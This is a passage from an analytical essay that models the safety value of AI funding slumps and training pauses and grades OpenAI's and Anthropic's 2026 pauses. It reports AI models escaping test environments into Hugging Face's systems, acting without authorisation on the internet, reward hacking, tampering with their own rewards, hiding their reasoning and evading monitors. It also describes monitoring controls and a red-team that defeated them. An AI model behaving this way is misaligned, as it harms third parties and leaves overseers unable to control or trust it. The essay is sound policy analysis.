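These rates are invented, but they lead to a useful rule. Each month of the slump subtracts 0.4 units, and each month of delay adds one. A year-long slump has to delay the capability by more than 4.8 months to help safety, and a two-year slump by more than 9.6 months. The two-year slump modelled earlier delayed AI by a little over nine months if algorithms kept improving at their usual rate, which would leave safety almost unchanged. If algorithms slowed too, the delay was about 17 months, and the gain would be about seven units.

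The gain also shrinks if safety budgets don't fully recover. If safety work returns to only 0.8 units a month after the one-year slump, researchers finish 14.4 units by month 21, and the gain falls from 4.2 units to 2.4.

### Does safety research need newer models?

The calculation so far assumes that a month of safety work is equally useful whether or not researchers have new models to study. This is the most important assumption, and experts disagree about it.

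Some think alignment research has to stay close to the frontier because certain problems don't exist in weaker models. For example, until a model could solve hard mathematics problems without writing out any steps, researchers couldn't test how to supervise one that did. Stronger models can also do more of the research themselves. On this view, researchers would spend a long pause refining methods for models that will soon be obsolete, and they couldn't yet study the problems that matter most.

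Others think there is plenty of safety work to do on current models. The 2023 open letter called on developers to use a pause to make "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" safer and easier to interpret, Bove reports. Researchers still can't fully explain how existing models work, and some of those models have already misbehaved badly. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent only six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to TNW, though they could surely have made use of six months.

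The case for newer models is weakest in the first few months of a pause, because developers released models so quickly in 2026 that researchers had a large backlog to study.

The table shows how the safety gain changes if work done during the slowdown is worth less than normal. The last row assumes developers recover five of the nine months, about the same proportion as in Gan's example.

| Slowdown | Full value | Half value | Quarter value | No value |
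|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump, capability in month 21 | +4.2 | +0.6 | −1.2 | −3.0 |
| Slump, capability in month 13 | −3.8 | −7.4 | −9.2 | −11.0 |
| Pause, capability in month 21 | +18.0 | +9.0 | +4.5 | 0 |
| Pause, capability in month 16 | +13.0 | +4.0 | −0.5 | −5.0 |

This comparison slightly understates the value of the slump, since some new models would still appear during it. Even so, the pause has much more room for error. With no catch-up, it can't set safety work back, because researchers still get their usual 12 months with newer models afterwards. With catch-up, it helps as long as work done during the pause is worth more than about 28 percent of normal work. If the developer didn't increase safety work at all, the threshold would be about 56 percent.

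The safety work would probably become less useful gradually. If it keeps its full value for three months, half for the next three and a quarter for the last three, the nine-month pause with no catch-up gains 10.5 units, more than half of them in the first three months.

Whoever reviews a pause should ask safety researchers what they are still learning. If the researchers are running out of useful experiments, the developer could train one slightly stronger model under tight security, for research only. This would give them something new to study without restarting the race to build stronger models, but it would also create another model that could escape or be stolen.

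### What a crash would do to the case for safety

A slump could also make people stop listening to safety researchers. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would discredit AI policy without stopping AI development. The leading developers would have lower valuations and somewhat less computing power, but Leicht, writing soon after GPT-5's release, thought most of the funding for the next few years of data centres was already committed.

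A collapse in AI share prices could damage policy by leading politicians to conclude that experts on frontier AI had been wrong, even if the models kept improving. These experts earned their credibility by saying that AI would advance faster than most people expected. Policies against catastrophic risks are especially vulnerable because they already lack firm support from either the right or the left. In Leicht's account, the American right dislikes regulation, and the left doubts that AI is advancing so fast. A crash could also encourage populists to attack AI in ways that have little to do with its most serious dangers.

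Leicht advises people who have made bold predictions to keep quiet for a while and return when the conversation picks up. That may be good for their reputations, but somebody would still have to argue for safety during the slump. Leicht also thinks the slump could help by leading politicians to stop judging AI by its latest products. Some of the worst risks come from models that companies use only internally, as the Hugging Face breach later showed.

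The breach also gave safety advocates evidence that doesn't depend on share prices. Burnham called for human control of AI after several weeks of falling AI shares. This suggests that the sell-off had not ended discussion of the subject, though one speech is weak evidence.

In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong predicts that a bust would hurt the safety field too, because many funders would leave, journalists would lose interest, and talented young people would be put off. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) But Armstrong thinks the field would also have more time to prepare, and existing models might help with alignment research.

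The amount of extra time would depend on why the bubble burst. Armstrong assumes that a bubble would mean LLMs aren't a path to human-level general AI. But he also accepts that companies might fail to make enough money from a technology that changes the world. In that case, the extra time would last only as long as the shortage of capital. AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026, so it would be risky to treat a fall in share prices as proof that LLMs can't lead to such AI.

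Armstrong also wants alignment researchers to work more closely with AI ethics specialists and to point to harm AI is already causing, such as chatbots that manipulate people. This would help the field survive a loss of interest in superintelligence, though ethics teams were among those that lost staff in the last downturn.

### Adding safety conditions while money is short

A slump can become a conditional pause if somebody adds an exit condition before the money returns. A developer that has postponed a large training run for lack of money could promise not to start it until an outside laboratory has approved its safeguards. Like any agreement made in a slump, the promise will be hardest to keep when funding recovers, so the developer needs a reason not to drop it.

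Lenders could provide one. They already attach conditions to loans. A loan to finish a half-built data centre might include these terms:

> The borrower may use this data centre to serve customers as soon as it opens. The borrower may use it for a frontier training run only after an outside laboratory confirms that the borrower has met its published safety conditions. The borrower will reserve a tenth of the site's computing capacity for safety research. If the borrower breaks these terms, its interest rate will rise by three percentage points until it complies. We will waive these terms only with the laboratory's consent.

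A higher interest rate is a more believable penalty than demanding full repayment, which could bankrupt the borrower and leave the lender with a loss. The laboratory's consent matters because a lender mainly wants to be repaid, and might waive a safety rule if a new model would bring in more revenue.

The borrower can still avoid the safety terms by repaying the loan early. When money becomes cheap again, another lender may offer a loan without them. The terms also wouldn't affect companies that don't need to borrow, or a run that the borrower moves to another site.

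A government that rescues a developer has more power than a private lender. It could make the safety terms last for a fixed number of years, even if the company repays early, and could apply them to all the company's data centres. But a rescue also shortens the slump. Suppose that in the example above, a government steps in after six months, and the capability arrives in month 16.5 instead of month 21. If safety work then returns to its normal one unit a month, researchers finish 14.1 units instead of 16.2, so the rescue halves the safety gain. To make up for this, the terms would have to go beyond a vague promise to take safety seriously and raise safety work to 1.2 units a month, 20 percent above normal, for the rest of the period.

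Governments may instead loosen rules to bring investors back. Leicht points out that AI investment already depends on political support, and that governments have waived burdensome licensing and energy limits to help the industry. If a crash threatened pensions and jobs, companies could plausibly argue that safety tests and reporting requirements were delaying the recovery. Dropping these rules would make catch-up easier and remove a reason for companies to keep their safety staff. It might not revive investment much if high interest rates or disappointing profits had caused the slump.

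Some help for the industry would be less harmful. A government could speed up permits for power lines or help laid-off workers without changing the rules on testing dangerous models. It could also fund safety research directly, which would be cheaper than usual if researchers were looking for work and data centres had spare chips.

All this is easier to arrange before a slump than during one. A company desperate for money will accept conditions it would normally refuse, but a government afraid of a recession may not want to impose any, and fewer people may be listening to safety advocates. Lawmakers could decide in advance that any public rescue of a frontier developer must come with published exit conditions and a minimum budget for safety work. Donors could set aside a few years of funding in assets other than AI shares and release it when companies start cutting their safety teams.

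## Judging the training pauses of summer 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each revealed that they had paused some of their AI training because of safety concerns. OpenAI had never done this before, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pauses were short and partial, and each company decided for itself when to restart, but they are the closest thing so far to a real conditional pause on frontier AI. They can usefully be compared with two events from June, a fall in AI shares and a US government order that took Anthropic's best models offline.

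### The incidents behind the pauses

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then investigated its own tests and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that AISI documented 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5.

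The Claude models had internet access without breaking out of anything. In Anthropic's three cases, another organisation's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, while AISI had granted access deliberately. These incidents are therefore less alarming than OpenAI's, though Anthropic concedes that its models were willing to do harm on the real internet to complete a test.

OpenAI soon had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Astra had played no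 part in the Hugging Face breach.

This second trigger worked roughly as an if-then commitment should. OpenAI had published the threshold years earlier. It tightened its controls while still unsure whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and confirmed 25 days later that Astra had.

The breach was a much worse trigger, because the harm had already happened. An internal OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised activity by the company's agents in late May, almost eight weeks before a security alert led to a full investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response. A two-week pause in June might have done more good than the one later that summer, but nobody senior enough to order it knew what the signs meant.

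### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses that covered different work:

- Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that let them run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited version and reviewed the rest case by case.
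- It halted RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release.
- It kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer.
- It paused Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company didn't say when the hold began. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its own models to the breach, it lasted 39 days.

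OpenAI used the time to rebuild its research systems. It now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and more barriers between risky work and the internet. Automated monitoring must cover all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and all tool use by Astra. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, so the research the pause was meant to help didn't have to wait for other work to move.

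The monitoring rule is itself a small conditional pause, and a clearer one than the large pause that produced it. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI calculates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, though it's easier to catch an incident after studying it.

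OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. This requirement continues after the pause ends, and it may slow the company more than the pause did. If two thirds of the computing in a 12-week training run needs monitoring, the run takes about 13 percent longer, or 1.6 weeks, without extra chips. A year of such training takes almost seven weeks longer. OpenAI can buy more chips to make up the time, but it can't use those chips to make its models more capable.

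### How OpenAI decided to restart

OpenAI's exit condition was partly clear, because an inspector could check whether a training run had the required isolation and monitoring. But on 18 August the company also wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting its largest run, and it didn't say how much. It started the run ten days later, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. Outsiders know what OpenAI built during the pause, but not what test result would have kept the run on hold.

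OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had done enough. It let two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the models' behaviour in the breach, and they published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They checked the cause of the pause, but not whether training had stopped or was safe to resume.

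A more relevant check came later, when one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR published the result on 22 October, eight weeks after the large run had restarted. Good testers find weaknesses in most systems, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too soon. But monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI relied on when it resumed, and outsiders should have tested it before the restart.

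### Anthropic's spring freeze

Anthropic had already held back some of its work in April, months before the incidents became public, because it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. These environments are the practice tasks, tools and scoring rules that a model trains on. If one has a loophole, the model may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. In February, Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on a model after finding signs of this.

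The company also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they were really thinking. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on these events, cites a figure of several percent of all runs from the company's risk report.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company next froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month, a narrower step than halting all training. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for loopholes, broken tasks or other faults. Each flagged environment had to pass a new review before it could be used in another training run. This is the best exit condition in any of the pauses because it applied to each environment separately, so sound ones could go back into use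 while faulty ones stayed out until fixed.

Also starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Requiring people to finish the safety work before they return is a good way to keep the effort from fading when more exciting work comes along. But Anthropic didn't publish the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were.

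The results also show the limits of a good exit condition. Anthropic admits that the security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and the incidents it reported in July happened in that area. The teams could meet every criterion on their lists without making those evaluations safer. In the review of RL environments, some staff dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

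### Anthropic's summer halt

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built an automated monitor for these environments, based on one that detects and blocks attempts to escape from a test. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed a better version of the monitor.

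Anthropic revealed this halt only when most of it was over. On 14 August it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had probably already stopped the higher-risk training by then. The two positions are compatible, since a company can halt its riskiest work without thinking it needs to stop everything. But anyone following the public statements would have thought that only OpenAI was pausing.

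*Anthropic has some alignment problems* says that Anthropic's halt was probably smaller than OpenAI's, and that neither came close to what PauseAI means by a pause. The size of Anthropic's halt is hard to judge from outside because the company didn't say what share of its RL training used the higher-risk environments.

### The order that took two Claude models offline

The US government's June order was much tougher on Anthropic than either company's pause, but it didn't stop any training. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer.

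A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, prompted the directive. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its objection was hard to answer because the government's letter gave no details of the concern.

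The order didn't say what Anthropic had to do to get its models back. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company worked with officials to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts their number at more than 100. The government withdrew the order on 30 June, after the Commerce Department evaluated the remaining risks.

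In some ways this looks like a well-designed conditional pause. Anthropic couldn't end it alone, government testers examined the fix, and access returned in stages. But Anthropic could train its next model throughout. The ban did cover its foreign employees, which may have slowed some research. The order also cut off access for any outside safety researchers who were using the models.

### Scoring the pauses

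The table shows a grade for each case, based on the standards set out earlier. The grades are judgments, and another reader might set several of them one step higher or lower.

| | OpenAI's pauses | Anthropic's April freeze | Anthropic's summer halt | June share slump | June access order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Fair: a breach, then a published threshold | Good: faults in training tasks | Fair: incidents in tests | Poor: doubts about profits | Poor: one narrow bypass |
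| Exit condition | Fair: clear on security, vague on alignment | Good: fix and re-certify each faulty environment | Fair: new monitor or human review | Poor: none | Poor: none published |
| Who judged it | Poor: OpenAI | Poor: Anthropic | Poor: Anthropic | Poor: investors | Good: the government |
| Commitment | Fair: a company policy under revision | Poor: no promise | Poor: no promise | None needed | Good: legal force |
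| Outside checking | Fair: outsiders studied the breach, and later the monitoring | Poor: none announced | Poor: a later review of the incidents | Fair: public accounts | Fair: government testing |
| Use of time | Good: security, monitoring, alignment | Good: repaired training tasks | Good: monitoring, isolation | Poor: no planned safety work | Fair: one new filter |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | About a month | Several weeks, longer for some work | No visible delay | 18 days |

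The share slump barely belongs in the table because it never became a funding slump. Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans within weeks of the fall in their shares. The slump gave safety researchers no extra time or new resources, but it did them no obvious harm.

The companies did best at using the time and worst at letting anyone else decide when the pauses should end. The reverse was true of the government order. Its legal force would have been valuable with a better trigger, and the order would have slowed development more if it had applied to training.

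Commitment is the hardest row to grade. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to hold back Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, and the company did slow down. But it was already rewriting the framework, so its next pause may depend on different rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the old text dated from 2023. OpenAI said it wanted a broader approach, which could turn out stricter or looser.

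In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Within six months the company had stopped some training anyway. This suggests that a company can pause without having promised to when the danger is close and the sacrifice is small enough. It is much weaker evidence that a company would pause if doing so meant losing its competitive position.

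### How much time the pauses gained

The pauses probably delayed frontier AI very little. OpenAI's two-week halt covered RL training on models meant for release, but researchers could continue with smaller runs, and the company could use its idle chips for other work. By early September only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such pauses, so rivals may have lost no time.

The earlier method for calculating the safety gain gives a rough estimate. Suppose a company pauses for two weeks and doubles its safety work. It gains four weeks of normal safety work if the full delay lasts, and two weeks if it catches up completely. OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment but gave no numbers, so it is unclear whether its work in those areas doubled. Anthropic may have gained more from its month in April, because it repaired a system that would otherwise have kept producing faulty training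 tasks.

The two companies' summer pauses also seem to have overlapped, as they would in a mutual pause. But Anthropic's rivals didn't know about its halt, so they couldn't take it into account. A pause announced afterwards may reassure the public, but it can't persuade a competitor to stop at the same time.

### What happened next

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large RL run. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the release didn't depend on it.

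Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave each model very hard security tasks in a simulated setting and watched whether it attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

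But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. So a low rate of observed misbehaviour is slightly weaker evidence of good behaviour in Astra than in Sol.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cyber tasks in July and found that all five cheated. In December the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes an independent measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic placed ahead of their rivals, taking the top seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4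 Neon in 8.0 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, while Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

### Did the pauses cause the improvement?

The two companies that paused now have the best-behaved models, but these results can't show that pausing is the reason. Companies willing to halt training for safety may also put more effort into alignment at other times, so their models might have ranked highest anyway. Google's two models differ from each other by far more than Gemini 4 Neon differs from Astra, which suggests that something other than a pause can have a large effect on behavior.

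Astra's improvement also has causes that predate the pause. OpenAI attributes it to several long-running projects, including changes to the data the model learned from before RL training began. The two-week pause may have given staff time to add more alignment training, but OpenAI hasn't separated its effect from that of the earlier projects.

The tests also provide limited evidence. OpenAI designed its test of hard security tasks after studying the breach, while it was also training models not to repeat that behaviour. Good results on that test are welcome, but they don't show how Astra would behave in a situation nobody had anticipated. AISI's July tests and Gray Swan's December tests used different tasks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. Any of these models may also have behaved better because it detected signs of a test.

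The best causal evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment on faulty environments. The company trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* also reports that impossible tasks raised the trained model's cheating rate from 37 to 97 percent, and that Anthropic's automated alignment audit detected no problems.

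The experiment makes it plausible that the April freeze helped, because the freeze removed faulty environments from training. But the experiment used a higher concentration of faults than Anthropic's normal environments, where the company found them in a little over a tenth. The experiment also doesn't show that a freeze was necessary. Anthropic might have repaired the environments while continuing to add new ones, though it had been falling behind when it tried.

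A developer could properly test whether the work done during a pause was useful by training two small models in the same way, except that one would use the old environments and safeguards and the other the new ones. An outside laboratory could then compare the models on unfamiliar tests. It is harder to tell whether the developer would have done the same work without pausing, and its staff would probably have to answer that.

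Better information can also make a company look less safe. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because it had become less certain. A pause that ends with a higher estimate of risk may have been useful, provided the company takes the new estimate seriously.

### Should pauses be predictable?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*) that companies should also use the time to build the serious preventive controls he thought were still missing.

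The companies would dispute that last point, since both had just installed new monitors and stronger barriers. Some of these, such as Anthropic's monitor for evaluations, do prevent harm by blocking an attempt before the model can carry it out. Others, including OpenAI's alerts, may let a model continue for up to an hour before anyone stops it.

Their case for deciding as they went along is that nobody had fully anticipated the problems they faced. A narrow halt let them continue safer work and lose much less than they would have by stopping everything. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, defended this approach, arguing that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a real effort and would have lost more researchers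 without the pause.

Anthropic partly agrees with Adler. It distinguishes decisions inside one company, which it had already made, from pacing across the industry, which needs government help and should be verifiable. It wants a lawful mechanism for industry-wide pacing "as soon as possible". Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI likewise told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pacing. Both companies had supported Pacing the Frontier a few weeks earlier.

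This is a fair reason for not having an industry-wide system in August, but it doesn't explain why either company's own pause was so hard to check. On 18 August OpenAI could have published the alignment tests that its largest run had to pass, asked METR to confirm that the run had stopped, and waited for an outside test of its monitors. None of this required a rival's cooperation or a new law. It might have added some weeks to the delay, which may be why a company preparing to sell shares would hesitate. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

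Both companies would have less excuse for improvising a second pause than they had for the first, because they now know which work they can stop quickly, roughly what monitoring costs, and how long it takes to repair a faulty training system. OpenAI can use that knowledge in the framework it is rewriting to set rules for what work stops, who confirms that it has stopped, and what result allows training to restart.
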